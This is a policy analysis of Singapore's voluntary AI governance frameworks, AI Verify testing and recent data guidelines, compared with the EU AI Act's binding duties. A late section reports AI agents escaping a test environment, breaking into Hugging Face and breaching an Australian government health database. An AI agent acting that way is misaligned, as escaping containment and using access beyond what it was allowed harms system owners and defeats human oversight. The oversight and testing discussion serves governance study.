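# Singapore's voluntary approach to AI governance compared with binding regulation

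## What Singapore's frameworks ask of companies and what the EU AI Act requires

Singapore has no general law on artificial intelligence (AI). Companies that build or use AI there work from three voluntary guides, the Model AI Governance Frameworks, together with official testing tools and older statutes on subjects such as personal data and medical devices. Lawyers call guides of this kind soft law, meaning official guidance that is meant to influence conduct but carries no legal penalty of its own. The European Union's AI Act, in force since 1 August 2024, is a binding horizontal law, meaning a single statute that covers AI across all sectors. South Korea, China and others have also passed binding AI rules.

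Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), under the Ministry of Digital Development and Information, both regulates and promotes the digital economy. The Personal Data Protection Commission (PDPC) enforces the data protection statute and is legally IMDA acting under a second designation.

### The three Model Frameworks

The Model Framework was first published in January 2019, and the current edition dates from January 2020. It covers what officials now call traditional AI, meaning systems that use past data to predict or classify. PDPC's *Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework* (2020) is a guide for organisations in any sector that deploy AI at scale. It does not cover firms that only use off-the-shelf office software with an added AI feature.

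The guidance has four areas: internal governance, human involvement in decisions, operations management, and communication with stakeholders. Internal governance means deciding who is responsible for an AI system and managing its risks through the company's existing controls. In one of the guidance's examples, Mastercard sends high-risk projects to an internal council and lets low-risk ones go straight to development. Operations management covers data and models, including checking datasets for bias and working on explainability, robustness and reproducibility. Communication covers what customers learn about the system and how they can object to what it does. As part of this, PDPC thinks it "reasonable" for a company to offer a review by a human when a fully automated decision may have a material effect on a consumer.

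PDPC's framework gives companies a method for deciding how closely people should oversee an AI system. The company plots the probability of harm against its severity, and the result guides a choice among three arrangements. A human in the loop approves every decision, as when a doctor considers diagnostic suggestions from software. A human over the loop supervises and can take control. With the human out of the loop, the system acts alone, which PDPC accepts for an online shop that recommends food products, since a bad suggestion does the shopper little harm. But the company itself defines harm, estimates its probability and severity, and weighs them against its commercial objectives. Two banks could therefore rate the same credit-scoring model very differently and both follow the guidance. The AI Act lists credit scoring as a high-risk use, so a bank's own view of the risk matters much less.

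The 2020 edition is voluntary, and following it does not exempt anyone from existing law. However, a company that has adopted it can point to that fact when it needs to demonstrate accountable practices under the data protection statute.

IMDA and its subsidiary, the AI Verify Foundation, jointly wrote a separate edition for generative AI, which produces text, images and other media. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Generative AI* came out in May 2024, after a consultation that opened that January, and has nine dimensions: accountability, data, trusted development and deployment, incident reporting, testing and assurance, security, content provenance (signals of where media came from), research on safety and alignment, and AI for the public good. Its audience is wider than that of the 2020 edition. IMDA's *Nine dimensions of the proposed Model AI Governance Framework*, an annex to the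 consultation draft, names policymakers, industry and researchers as the parties who must each do their share.

Several of the nine dimensions cover work that no single company can do. The research dimension, for example, concerns cooperation among national AI safety institutes, which a bank that installs a chatbot cannot organise. Much of this edition is therefore an agenda for governments and model developers. The most concrete recommendation for industry, also voluntary, is a disclosure resembling a food label. According to Holistic AI, a vendor of governance software, developers would list their data sources, their safety evaluations and the model's intended use.

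The third edition, IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), covers AI systems that plan and take actions with limited human involvement. IMDA published it in January 2026, then revised it on 20 May and again on 5 June after feedback from more than 60 companies. It is for organisations that deploy agents, whether they build or buy them. Its four dimensions are assessing and bounding the risks upfront, making humans meaningfully accountable, implementing technical controls and processes, and enabling end users to act responsibly.

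IMDA recommends that a company require human approval before an AI agent does anything irreversible, such as making a payment or permanently deleting data. For higher-risk actions, it prefers controls built into the system to instructions in the agent's prompt, which the agent can ignore or lose track of. If an agent should not use a tool, for example, the company should block the tool. In one case study, Dayos, an enterprise software company, sorted its internal IT requests by severity, reversibility and the feasibility of human review. Its agent resolves about 60 per cent of them, such as password resets, without an engineer. For another 30 per cent, it proposes a fix that an engineer must approve. It does not handle the remaining 10 per cent, which include security changes.

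The May revision added risks that arise when several agents interact, advice on agents from outside suppliers, and measures against automation bias, the tendency to over-trust a system that has worked well so far. IMDA suggests tracking how often human reviewers overrule the agent and how long they take, since a reviewer who approves everything within seconds is probably not checking the agent's work. On 6 November 2026, the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore (2026), with IMDA and the government's technology agency, issued a joint advisory on the safe use of personal AI agents. The agentic edition also carries no penalty, so a company that lets its agent make payments unsupervised disregards IMDA's advice but breaks the law only if another rule forbids it.

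### The statutes behind the guidance

Chambers' *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026), a practice guide by the Singapore law firm Drew & Napier, confirms that Singapore has no AI law that applies across sectors, but lists several statutes that affect AI. The Personal Data Protection Act 2012 governs private-sector use of personal data, including data used to train AI systems or processed by them. Under the Health Products Act 2007, companies must register medical devices that use machine learning before anyone uses them. The Online Safety (Relief and Accountability) Act 2025 creates a statutory tort of "inauthentic material abuse", which covers content made with generative AI. Other recent statutes cover realistic fakes of election candidates and AI-generated intimate images and child abuse material. Contract and tort law also apply.

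The Workplace Fairness Act 2025 prohibits employers from discriminating on grounds such as age, sex, race and disability, including through a biased hiring algorithm. Parliament has passed the Act, but the government planned to bring it into force only at the end of 2027. Until then, employers are subject to the older Tripartite Guidelines on Fair Employment Practices. The manpower minister told Parliament in November 2024 that these guidelines apply whatever technology an employer uses to help make decisions.

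Most of these laws apply to an outcome, such as a discriminatory rejection or a faked image, and few require a company to examine its AI system beforehand. Medical devices are the main exception, and Singapore's approach to them looks much like Europe's.

Guidance that interprets a binding law is a third kind of document, between the statutes and the Model Frameworks. On 20 July 2026, the PDPC issued final advisory guidelines of this kind on the use of personal data in generative AI. The consultation ran from 2 June to 1 July and drew responses from 40 organisations.

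Sources differ on what the guidelines make compulsory. Xinhua's *Singapore requires consent for reuse of user data in GenAI development* (2026) reported that organisations would need users' consent before using data collected for other purposes to develop generative models. Tabla's *AI-Specific Notifications Mandatory for Firms Using Personal Data to Train AI models* (2026), a Straits Times report, described the new notices to users as mandatory. Baker McKenzie (2026) reads the requirements more narrowly, saying that a company should first check whether it can rely on deemed consent or on one of the Act's exceptions, such as those for business improvement and research. The company must obtain consent and provide an "AI-Specific Notification" only if none of these applies. Baker McKenzie advises companies, which benefit from a narrow reading, but its reading looks right because the exceptions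 are in the Act and advisory guidelines cannot repeal them.

When a company does rely on consent for large-scale training or fine-tuning, the guidelines no longer accept a general statement that personal data may be used for "new product development". Users must be able to understand which types of data the company will use, how it will use them in training, and what the model is for. The company may choose the wording and where it appears, such as in a privacy policy or an in-product notice. It does not have to build a dedicated opt-out channel, although the Act itself lets people withdraw consent. It may not make a service conditional on consent to AI training beyond what is reasonable for providing that service.

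The guidelines set out how the regulator reads the consent provisions of the Act, and they create no new offence. If a company trains a model on customer records and relies on an old "product development" clause, the regulator could find that it never had valid consent, which is a breach of the Act. A court could read the Act differently, but few companies will want to be the test case. How much the guidelines change in practice depends on the exceptions. If most companies can bring their training under the business improvement exception, few users will ever see a notice.

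Under the guidelines, companies may also collect publicly available data without consent, but data behind a paywall or a registration page may not qualify. People keep the right to request access to their data and corrections to it after training. Xinhua notes that these requests are hard to honour once a model has been trained on the data, and the PDPC recommends handling them case by case. The deployer, rather than the model provider or system provider, bears primary responsibility for compliance.

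On the same day, the government also published a purely voluntary guideline. It recommends that chatbot providers put essential information, such as what the chatbot is for and how it may handle data, on a single "information card". According to Tabla, Google, Meta, DBS Bank and Singapore Airlines were among the companies that would produce their own versions within twelve months.

### The AI Act's tiers and duties

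The AI Act sets duties according to how a system is used. It prohibits some practices, including social scoring, manipulation that causes significant harm, and emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, with narrow exceptions. The next tier, high-risk systems, covers listed uses, such as hiring, credit scoring or access to education, and safety components of products that EU law already regulates, such as machinery. A third tier carries only transparency duties. People must be told that they are talking to a machine, and providers of generative systems must mark synthetic content in a machine-readable way. Most other software, such as a spam filter, carries no specific duties beyond staff training.

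The EU AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, the large models on which other companies build their products. Providers must keep technical documentation, give information to the companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of the most capable models must also evaluate and reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. The food-label disclosure in Singapore's 2024 edition covers some of the same topics, but it is voluntary.

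The EU AI Act places the heaviest obligations on the provider of a high-risk system, the company that develops it or has it developed and supplies it under its own name. Before sale, the provider must set up risk management, control the quality of its data, write technical documentation, build in logging and human oversight, and pass a conformity assessment. After sale, it must monitor the system and report serious incidents. The deployer, which uses the system in its own work, has fewer obligations. It must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, keep the logs, and tell people when the system helps to make decisions about them. Public bodies and some private deployers, including banks that score credit, must also assess the effect on fundamental rights. These rules also apply to a Singaporean company that sells its system in the EU.

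Voluntary and binding rules can lead to similar safeguards. IMDA's agentic edition includes a case study of X0PA, a recruitment software company. Recruiters who use its software approve the shortlist and the final selection, see the reasons for each ranking, and can overrule the software. The AI Act would legally require much the same oversight of a hiring tool, along with documentation, logs, an assessment before sale and notice to candidates. The case study gives no figures on how often recruiters overruled the software, and a voluntary scheme does not oblige the company to collect them.

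### Which EU duties apply in December 2026

The comparison also depends on the date, because much of the AI Act has yet to take effect. The prohibitions have applied since 2 February 2025 and the duties for general-purpose models since 2 August 2025, although models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. The transparency duties began on 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed amendments that included some extra months for existing generative systems to add the required marking.

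The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026 for listed uses and a year later for regulated products. EU legislators then agreed to amend the Act. The recitals in the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), the compromise text that member states' representatives confirmed on 13 May 2026, attribute this to delays in the technical standards that were to show providers how to comply and in the national arrangements for supervision and conformity assessment. The Commission had proposed 2 December 2027 as the latest start for listed uses and 2 August 2028 for products, and Parliament and Council both entered negotiations with those as fixed dates. The original dates stand unless the amending regulation is in force.

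Under the amended timetable, an employer in Paris that buys a hiring tool in December 2026 does not yet have high-risk duties under the AI Act. It does have duties under European data protection and equality law, much as an employer in Singapore has under Singapore's own statutes. For the next year, the two systems differ most on prohibited practices, transparency and general-purpose models. In hiring and credit, where people usually expect the AI Act to matter most, the systems still differ mainly in what companies must prepare for.

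Besides changing dates, the amendments loosen some requirements and tighten others. They narrow the term "safety component" so that an AI feature inside a regulated product no longer counts if its only purpose is convenience, user assistance or better performance. A duty to ensure that staff have sufficient AI literacy becomes a duty to take measures that support it. The Council of the European Union's text also adds a prohibition on AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material. It covers providers that intend such output and those that could foresee it but took no reasonable precautions. A deployer breaches it only by using a system to generate such material.

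### Quasi-regulation

*Governing intelligence* (Allen, Loo and Luna Campoverde, 2025) classifies Singapore's approach as quasi-regulatory, on a scale that runs from industry self-regulation through co-regulation and quasi-regulation to direct regulation. The paper takes the term from the legal scholar Jerrold Soh and colleagues, and uses it for arrangements through which a government influences businesses to comply without making formal rules. It treats quasi-regulation as another name for soft law.

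The label "quasi-regulation" fits Singapore's three Model Frameworks well but the whole system less so. Allen and colleagues count interpretive guides as soft law, which would include the July 2026 data protection guidelines, yet a company that ignores them may breach a statute. Their article was published before those guidelines and the employment and online safety statutes of 2025, and they acknowledge that most countries mix the categories. The term is best kept for guidance written specifically for AI, which sits on top of a growing body of ordinary binding law.

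| Instrument | Addressee | Content | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model Framework, 2020 | Organisations deploying traditional AI at scale | Four areas; the company rates its own risks | Voluntary |
| Model Framework for generative AI, 2024 | Developers, other industry, policymakers, researchers | Nine dimensions, including food-label disclosure | Voluntary |
| Model Framework for agentic AI, 2026 | Organisations deploying agents | Four dimensions; human approval before irreversible actions | Voluntary |
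| Data protection guidelines, July 2026 | Organisations using personal data in generative AI | Specific notice where consent is the basis for large-scale training | Advisory, but interpret a binding Act |
| EU AI Act | Providers and deployers, including foreign firms selling into the EU | Prohibitions, high-risk duties, transparency, general-purpose models | Binding; high-risk duties postponed under the 2026 amendments |

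## Why ministers prefer guidance and when they say they would legislate

Josephine Teo, the Minister for Digital Development and Information, has made most of the public case for relying on guidance. She and her ministry, MDDI, make several arguments that each depend on different facts.

### Existing law

In October 2025 Andre Low, an opposition MP from the Workers' Party, asked how the government planned to regulate AI agents. MDDI (2025) answered that broad statutes, including the Personal Data Protection Act, the Workplace Fairness Act and the Broadcasting Act, already covered many AI risks. It also cited sector guidelines in healthcare, finance and law. In July 2026 it repeated the argument and added the Online Criminal Harms Act, which lets the police disrupt scams that use AI.

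Relying on existing laws works when a statute forbids the result regardless of the tool used, the victim can tell that something went wrong, and somebody is at fault. Scams mostly meet those conditions. A biased hiring tool often doesn't, because a rejected applicant seldom knows that software ranked her or how it ranked the other applicants. The Workplace Fairness Act was also not yet in force when MDDI cited it.

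Cai Yinzhou, an MP from the governing People's Action Party, raised a harder case in a question that MDDI (2026) answered in May. A language model's output varies by chance, so some risk of serious harm remains even after a company has taken reasonable precautions. Negligence law generally compensates people only when someone failed to take reasonable care, so the victim of such an accident could have no claim. Existing law probably deals with deliberate misuse of AI much better than with unintended harm.

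### Immature tests and the EU's postponement

After Indonesia and Malaysia blocked xAI's chatbot Grok, Cai asked whether IMDA would make content filters and watermarks compulsory for high-risk tools. MDDI (2026) replied in February that testing standards and technical solutions were "still developing" and that it would update its policies as these matured.

A few days earlier, at a summit in India, Teo had said that badly targeted requirements may not only slow innovation but also give citizens a "false promise" of protection (Teo, 2026, *Remarks by Minister Josephine Teo at AI Safety at the Global Level*). Suppose a law required every hiring tool to pass a bias test, but the test missed the kind of bias that matters most in Singapore. The vendor would then benefit from a result that misled applicants.

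Many possible duties, however, don't depend on a test. A company can tell customers that they are dealing with an AI agent, keep logs, report serious incidents and offer a human review without any agreed benchmark. A test that measures the wrong thing can also mislead people even if it is voluntary. Teo's own position is less cautious than MDDI's reply. She compared AI to an IKEA couch, which the shop has tested so that the buyer doesn't have to, and said it was unreasonable to expect users to set safety conditions themselves, so policymakers had to work out where to make requirements mandatory. This supports choosing rules carefully but doesn't justify delaying all of them.

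The EU's decision to postpone its duties for high-risk AI systems is the best evidence for the ministry's view. The technical standards were not ready on time even though the law had passed, and companies that prepared early bore costs that slower competitors could put off.

But the EU's delay is weak evidence against legislating early in general. The EU's prohibitions and its duties for general-purpose models took effect on schedule. Part of the delay came from setting up supervision in 27 member states, a problem that Singapore, with one government, would largely avoid. EU legislators also kept the high-risk duties and used the same amendments to add a new prohibition. The original deadline may have led companies and standards bodies to start work earlier, although one case isn't enough to show that.

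Singapore's own statutes can take as long as the EU's to come into force. The Workplace Fairness Act is due to start at about the same time as the EU's duties for hiring tools under the amended timetable. In Digital Journal's *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* (2026), an AFP report from October, EU officials defend their law as strong enough because it forces companies to assess and reduce risks under threat of large fines or bans. Most of its requirements for high-risk uses have yet to take effect.

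### Learning before writing rules

MDDI's third argument is that regulators learn from guidelines what rules to write. In its July reply to Alex Yeo, another governing-party MP, MDDI (2026) said that sector guidelines may not be "for compliance at the outset" but give agencies useful feedback for later policies. Two weeks later, Teo said the errors and safety issues of AI agents were "honestly not completely well understood" (Young, 2026). Regulators who don't know how agents fail can easily write the wrong rule.

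Guidance can be revised quickly. For example, after feedback from companies, IMDA revised the agentic Model Framework within about four months of publishing it, which is faster than most parliaments could amend a statute.

However, the feedback comes from companies that choose to give it, and a company whose agent has made an embarrassing mistake has little reason to volunteer the details. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong came close to acknowledging this on 28 October 2026, at a virtual leaders' meeting on frontier AI (the most advanced models). He said that current knowledge about the safety of these models comes from their developers, according to AsiaOne's *PM Wong proposes international AI incident-reporting pilot to strengthen frontier AI safety* (2026). He added that users also see serious failures and near misses, but that these may not trigger any existing reporting requirement.

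Wong proposed an international pilot, modelled on aviation, in which interested countries would agree on categories of incident and exchange information securely. A domestic duty to report serious incidents would serve the same purpose without dictating how companies build their systems. The argument that regulators should learn more before legislating therefore supports delaying detailed design rules, but it also supports requiring incident reports sooner, because regulators need that information to learn.

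### Small size and trust

Singapore's officials often argue from the country's size. Jasmin Lau, then a minister of state at MDDI, said in a May debate on jobs, "We cannot slow down the development of AI" (Lau, 2026, *Speech by MOS Jasmin Lau for Parliamentary Motion*). Teo made a related point on 2 October, saying that the safeguards leading developers build in are not enough because malicious users can download open models and run them on their own machines (Chee, 2026, *Use AI to fight AI threats as part of Singapore’s multi-layered approach*).

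A rule on how a bank in Singapore uses a credit-scoring model binds the bank, wherever the model comes from. The argument that a national AI law would burden local firms and leave the models unchanged assumes that useful rules must govern how developers build models, which is wrong for much of what the AI Act covers. It also assumes that foreign developers would leave a market of about six million people rather than adapt to it, which may well be right for expensive demands.

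Teo's favourite comparison also counts against the pessimistic reading. At the February summit she pointed out that Singapore owns neither Boeing nor Airbus, yet must care how manufacturers build aircraft if it wants to run an air hub. Singapore has used binding powers to decide whether to admit aircraft it doesn't make. In March 2019, after two fatal crashes, its aviation regulator suspended Boeing 737 MAX flights into and out of the country, a day before the United States grounded the aircraft.

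The last argument is commercial. In GovInsider's *Sustained efforts needed to build global trust in an AI-driven era*, Teo said that people will not use a technology they do not trust. Trust also matters internationally. In *Remarks by Minister Josephine Teo at the Fireside Chat on AI*, Teo (2026) described Singapore as a "trusted node", a place to which other countries will keep supplying their most advanced technology because they expect nobody there to abuse it.

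Companies are investing in Singapore. In May 2026 the country announced that it would host OpenAI's first Applied AI Lab outside the United States, with an investment of more than US$234 million, according to the Reuters interview in Free Malaysia Today's *Singapore in talks with tech firms about adding ‘nutrition labels’*. But Reuters also described Singapore as neutral ground, popular with both American and Chinese startups, which could explain the investment even if the Model Frameworks had no effect.

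Trust is a reason to have safeguards, but it favours voluntary ones only if binding ones would drive companies away, or if the public trusts guidance as much as binding rules. Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, seemed to doubt that binding rules would drive companies away when he told the United Nations on 26 September 2026, "Rules do not stop us or slow us down" (Garekar, 2026, *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety*). He was speaking of international rules, but his reason was that rules give people the confidence to move faster, which seems to apply to domestic rules too.

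Teo has also argued that AI regulation cannot solve problems such as inequality, and that these need housing, education and help for people changing jobs. That seems right. She accepts in the same passage that AI safety needs guardrails, but her argument has little bearing on whether they should be compulsory.

### How guidance turns into law

Singapore can legislate on AI quickly. The government introduced the Elections (Integrity of Online Advertising) (Amendment) Bill on 9 September 2024, with a general election due by November 2025, and Parliament passed it on 15 October, about five weeks later. The law bans online election advertising that uses AI or other digital means to realistically show a candidate saying or doing something he or she did not. The ban runs from the writ of election to the close of polling. Candidates can ask the returning officer to act against such advertising,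 and a social media company that disobeys an order to remove it faces a fine of up to S$1 million. The law first applied at the general election of May 2025.

The speed makes sense because the problem was narrow. The harm was easy to describe, the election period was short, and taking content down was a familiar remedy. Teo said in February 2026 that the government wants to move very quickly when it is clear what needs to be done. Her example was the 2025 online safety law, which requires services to remove harmful content after notification. Both that law and the election law act mainly on the publication of content, and neither requires a developer to test a model. The election law did not grow out of earlier guidance, so it is evidence that Singapore can act fast against a specific harm, but it is not an example of the learning process that MDDI describes.

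That process is easier to see in finance. In November 2018 the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the central bank and financial regulator, published principles on fairness, ethics, accountability and transparency in the use of AI. It then worked with banks on methods for applying them, and in December 2024 it described good practices from a review of banks. In November 2025 it opened a consultation on Guidelines on AI Risk Management for all financial institutions. Under the draft, boards would oversee AI risk, and firms would keep an inventory of their AI uses, judge how much each one matters, and apply controls from development to retirement.

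In its July 2026 reply, MDDI said only that MAS "has consulted on" these guidelines, which suggests that they were not yet final. Even final guidelines would not be law. Breaching a MAS guideline is not in itself an offence, but MAS can take a breach into account when it assesses an institution's risk. A bank needs its licence and deals with MAS all the time, so it has far more reason to comply than a retailer has to follow IMDA's guidance. In almost eight years, MAS has moved from broad principles to detailed supervisory expectations without writing a binding rule specifically for AI.

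Employment law has moved slowly from guidance to statute. The Tripartite Guidelines on Fair Employment Practices date from 2007, and the statute that builds on them will take effect about twenty years later.

The government's measures for consumers are still voluntary. During the 2026 budget debate, Teo announced a study of "nutrition labels" for AI applications, according to Conventus Law, a legal publisher. In May she told Reuters that the labels would indicate right and "not-so-correct" ways of using a product, and that the government might start with a voluntary framework and see how effective the labels were before taking the next step. She did not say what would count as effective. The chatbot guidelines of July 2026, with their information card, take a similar approach, and MDDI (2026) described them in September as a "voluntary baseline".

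Singapore has moved quickly from voluntary to binding rules before. It launched a voluntary cybersecurity label for smart home devices in October 2020, and from April 2021 it required Wi-Fi routers to meet the label's lowest level. But a router is a well-defined product with known weaknesses, such as default passwords. Regulators would find it much harder to list the weaknesses of a general chatbot.

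### Questions about triggers

MPs have repeatedly tried to find out what would make the government move from guidance to law. In October 2025, Low asked for a specific plan on AI agents, including any new legal powers. MDDI replied that existing rules applied and that it was reviewing how to strengthen them and running trials to understand the technology.

In May 2026 Sylvia Lim, also of the Workers' Party, asked what triggers would lead the government to turn the agentic framework into enforceable standards for high-risk sectors. MDDI (2026) named no triggers, saying that uses and safeguards were still evolving and that it would monitor them with sector regulators and adjust the framework as necessary.

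Yeo got the fullest answer, on 7 July. He quoted the government's promise in its updated national AI strategy to "regulate or legislate where necessary and effective", and asked what risk factors or thresholds it would use to decide when to do so. MDDI gave three factors: how a technology is deployed, the nature of the harm it may cause, and whether existing measures deal with that harm effectively. It gave no threshold. Yeo also asked whether the ministry would mandate human oversight of fully automated decisions that materially affect people, such as decisions about jobs. MDDI did not commit to that or rule it out.

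MDDI has since used this as its standard answer. When Cai asked in August whether high-consequence uses of agents would face mandatory requirements, MDDI (2026) referred him to the reply to Yeo. Cassandra Lee, also of the governing party, asked in September about compulsory disclosures for AI in healthcare, AI that children use and AI that handles personal data. MDDI listed the same three factors and also referred her to the July reply.

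The factors are sensible and fit the election law well, but they are much less helpful for a hiring tool. Employers use such tools at scale, and losing a job unfairly is a serious harm, so the decision depends on the third factor, whether existing measures work. Nobody can know that yet, because the main statute has not taken effect and no rule requires employers to report how their tools perform. The government needs evidence of failure before it acts, and a voluntary system produces little of it.

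The government could set a date for reviewing whether legislation is needed, or commit to a review after a serious incident at a company that had followed the guidance. Either would let MPs and companies predict its next step better than three unweighted factors do. Neither would require a fixed numerical threshold, which MDDI could reasonably say would become outdated. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than a set amount of computation, but developers keep finding ways to get more capability from less computation.

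### September to November 2026

The debate intensified after OpenAI disclosed in July that its agents had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI software. On 17 September, amid calls from leading developers to slow down, Teo again compared AI with aviation. She wrote that passengers fly because thousands of standards and regulations keep them safe, and that "in time to come, we will need similar set-ups for AI." In *AI may need aviation-style safety regulations to gain trust*, Lee (2026) took this as a sign that regulation may follow.

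The September post changed the emphasis more than the policy. She had made the same comparison in February, when she said that safety work would very often lead to regulations and laws. In September she named no bill or date, and none of the Singaporean efforts she cited (AI Verify, the AI Safety Institute and the Model Frameworks) binds companies.

Singapore went further abroad, joining the EU and about twenty other countries in a declaration on frontier models in late September. Garekar describes the declaration as a call for binding government oversight in place of corporate self-regulation. In the same week, Balakrishnan asked the United Nations to consider a framework convention on AI safeguards, a broad treaty like the one that governs climate negotiations. These positions are consistent with voluntary rules at home if the government believes that countries can influence frontier developers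 only by acting together. That belief would be a weaker reason for giving local banks and employers only guidance.

On 23 September, Australia's prime minister revealed that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health database in June. At least three Singaporean MPs then filed questions about agents, according to AsiaOne's *'Cannot wait for others to tell us'* (2026). Teo said the government was studying stronger safeguards for high-risk uses as systems grew more autonomous, CNA's *Singapore studying stronger safeguards for high-risk AI uses* (2026) reported on 6 October. The next day, Tan's *Existing guidelines apply to agentic AI risks; government reviewing safeguards* (2026) reported MDDI's position that current guidelines already applied to agents while a review went on.

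Low had received almost the same answer a year earlier. The new answer adds a focus on high-risk uses, a category the AI Act also uses to sort its duties. But "safeguards" could mean a statute, a licence condition or another set of guidelines. IMDA announced the first practical measures on 14 October, including a testing guide for agents and an accreditation scheme for testing firms (AsiaOne, *'No single safeguard is sufficient'*, 2026).

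Lau, by then a senior minister of state, gave the most detailed statement on 4 November. Tin Pei Ling, a governing-party MP, had proposed a national registry where anyone could check an AI agent's identity and what its owner had authorised it to do. According to AsiaOne's *'Who answers for AI agents?'* (2026), Lau supported the aim and described work under way. MAS is developing a system with financial institutions and AI firms to verify an agent's identity and authority before a transaction and keep records for audit. IMDA is exploring with Google, Cloudflare and others whether the internet's domain name system could identify agents. The government's technology agency is building an internal registry of public-sector agents and the officers responsible for them.

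Lau said the government would work with industry and build on emerging standards before assessing whether a national registry might eventually be needed. She insisted that someone must always answer for what an agent does, but did not propose a law to establish who. The joint advisory on personal AI agents, issued two days later, is also guidance.

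## Testing as a substitute for legal duties, and how many companies take part

A company that wants to show it follows Singapore's guidance can test its AI system voluntarily. The main instrument is AI Verify, a testing framework with a software toolkit. IMDA and PDPC released it for an international pilot in May 2022 and made the code public in June 2023. The AI Verify Foundation now runs it.

### How AI Verify works

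The AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Testing Framework* covers 11 principles: transparency, explainability, reproducibility, safety, security, robustness, fairness, data governance, accountability, human oversight, and inclusive growth and well-being. It breaks each principle into outcomes and each outcome into processes, and lists the evidence that would document each process. For every process, the company ticks Yes, No or N/A and can add an explanation. One transparency check, for example, is whether the company tells people which factors led to a decision that an AI system made or strongly influenced. A fairness check is whether it consulted affected groups, such as people with disabilities, about what counts as fair.

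The toolkit's checklist has 85 process checks, according to the AI Verify Foundation's *How It Works*. An update in May 2025 extended the framework to generative AI, for which the foundation now lists 106 checks. A company answers Yes to record that it has documentary evidence, and for many checks an internal policy document is enough. It could therefore truthfully answer Yes to many checks even if its staff ignore the policy.

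For the technical tests, the company loads the model file and a test dataset, and the software analyses the model's predictions without looking at its internal workings. The fairness test compares results between groups, such as men and women. The explainability test estimates how much each input, such as income or age, contributes to the predictions. The robustness test alters the test data slightly and measures how much accuracy falls. All three tests work only on traditional models. For generative AI, companies can use a separate tool, Project Moonshot, which runs standard question sets and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke bad output).

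The toolkit then produces a report, such as the AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Sample Report* (2023), which uses dummy data for an imaginary lender. The lender answers Yes to 32 of the 85 checks, No to 29 and "Not Applicable" to 24. The summary page lists all three technical tests as successfully run, which means only that the software finished. In the robustness test, the model's accuracy drops from 50 per cent to 26 per cent. The eight inputs behind its predictions include gender and race. The report says the company "can consider" sharing these factors with stakeholders and could explore ways to make the model more robust.

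AI Verify has no pass mark. The AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Primer* (2023) explains that the toolkit does not define ethical standards. This is reasonable because an error rate that is harmless in a film recommender could be unacceptable in a credit model, but it leaves the company to decide whether its own results are good enough. The company also decides who sees the report, because it runs the software itself and has no duty to file the results anywhere. The framework recommends sharing information with users and authorities, but a company may answer No to that check.

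### An invented example

In an invented example, 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply for jobs through a hiring tool. The tool shortlists 300 of the men (30 per cent) and 210 of the women (21 per cent). The women's rate divided by the men's is 0.7, a ratio that AI Verify calls disparate impact.

A common American rule of thumb treats a ratio below 0.8 as a warning. The hiring-software vendor pymetrics uses that threshold in *Understanding Your Assessment*, a summary of its audit under a New York City law. In the invented case, the employer learns that women get through at 70 per cent of the men's rate, which is low enough to investigate. The ratio doesn't show why the rates differ, since the tool might penalise career breaks or the two groups of applicants might differ in their qualifications.

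The employer may also never see the 0.7, because the owner of the system chooses the fairness measure. The AI Verify Foundation offers guiding questions for this choice, since the literature contains more than 20 measures and no system can satisfy them all at once. In the foundation's example of a job-application model, the answers lead to a different measure, which compares the share of each group's qualified candidates that the model selects.

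Suppose 400 of the men and 280 of the women were qualified, and the tool shortlisted three-quarters of each group and nobody else. On this measure the gap between men and women is zero, even though the ratio of shortlisting rates is still 0.7. Both results are correct, and which one matters more depends largely on who decided which candidates were qualified. If the "qualified" label comes from past hiring decisions that favoured men, the second measure will not show the bias.

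After seeing either result, the employer could retrain the model, have recruiters check the rejected applications, or carry on as before. The toolkit doesn't require anyone to correct the model, tell the applicants or inform a regulator. Any duty to act would have to come from other laws, such as those on discrimination.

### The pilot and the sandbox

AI Verify lets a company assess itself. In February 2025, IMDA and the AI Verify Foundation began the Global AI Assurance Pilot, an experiment with outside testers. The ground rules in the foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems* required a generative AI application that was live or about to go live. An external firm had to test the whole application, not just the underlying language model. The pilot excluded checks on company processes.

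By May 2025 the organisers had matched 17 deployers with 16 testing firms, from Singapore and eight other places. The applications came from ten industries and included chatbots, document summaries, translation and code generation. Twelve of the 17 served internal users, and most had a human in the loop, so few systems in the pilot served the public without human supervision.

The AI Verify Foundation reported that ready-made test questions were of little use except for checking offensive or unsafe content. Most participants had to build test data for their own application. They often used a second language model to grade the answers because people could not read them all, but they found that people still had to check its grading. They learned to examine intermediate steps as well as the final output, and checking those steps matters most for agents.

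One pilot case shows how hard testing can be, even for a narrow task. The application scored job candidates' answers to three interview questions, for hiring managers to use in initial screening. According to the AI Verify Foundation's *Fairly AI x Mind* (2025), the same input could produce different scores, so the testers struggled to decide how many times to repeat a test before trusting the result. They also had to define a good answer. These difficulties support the ministry's argument that testing standards are immature, at least for generative AI.

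The pilot became a permanent programme, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, in July 2025. Deployers and testers negotiate their own terms and aim to finish within three months. Under the rules in the AI Verify Foundation's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2025), the test results stay confidential between the two firms. IMDA and other regulators do not receive them unless a participant requests it, and a participant can choose not to involve regulators at all. The firms publish a case study of their methods without the results, and nobody certifies the application.

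These terms probably make companies more willing to take part. The published methods are useful to other testers but much less useful to people affected by the system. In one case from 2026, the recruitment software company impress.ai had the testing firm Asenion examine a product that scores CVs and interviews candidates by chat. The interviewer works without a human in the loop. According to the AI Verify Foundation, Asenion generated synthetic CVs, some matched to the make-up of Singapore's population, and calculated selection ratios by race, gender and the two combined. The case study does not give the ratios, so a job applicant cannot tell whether the product did better than 0.7.

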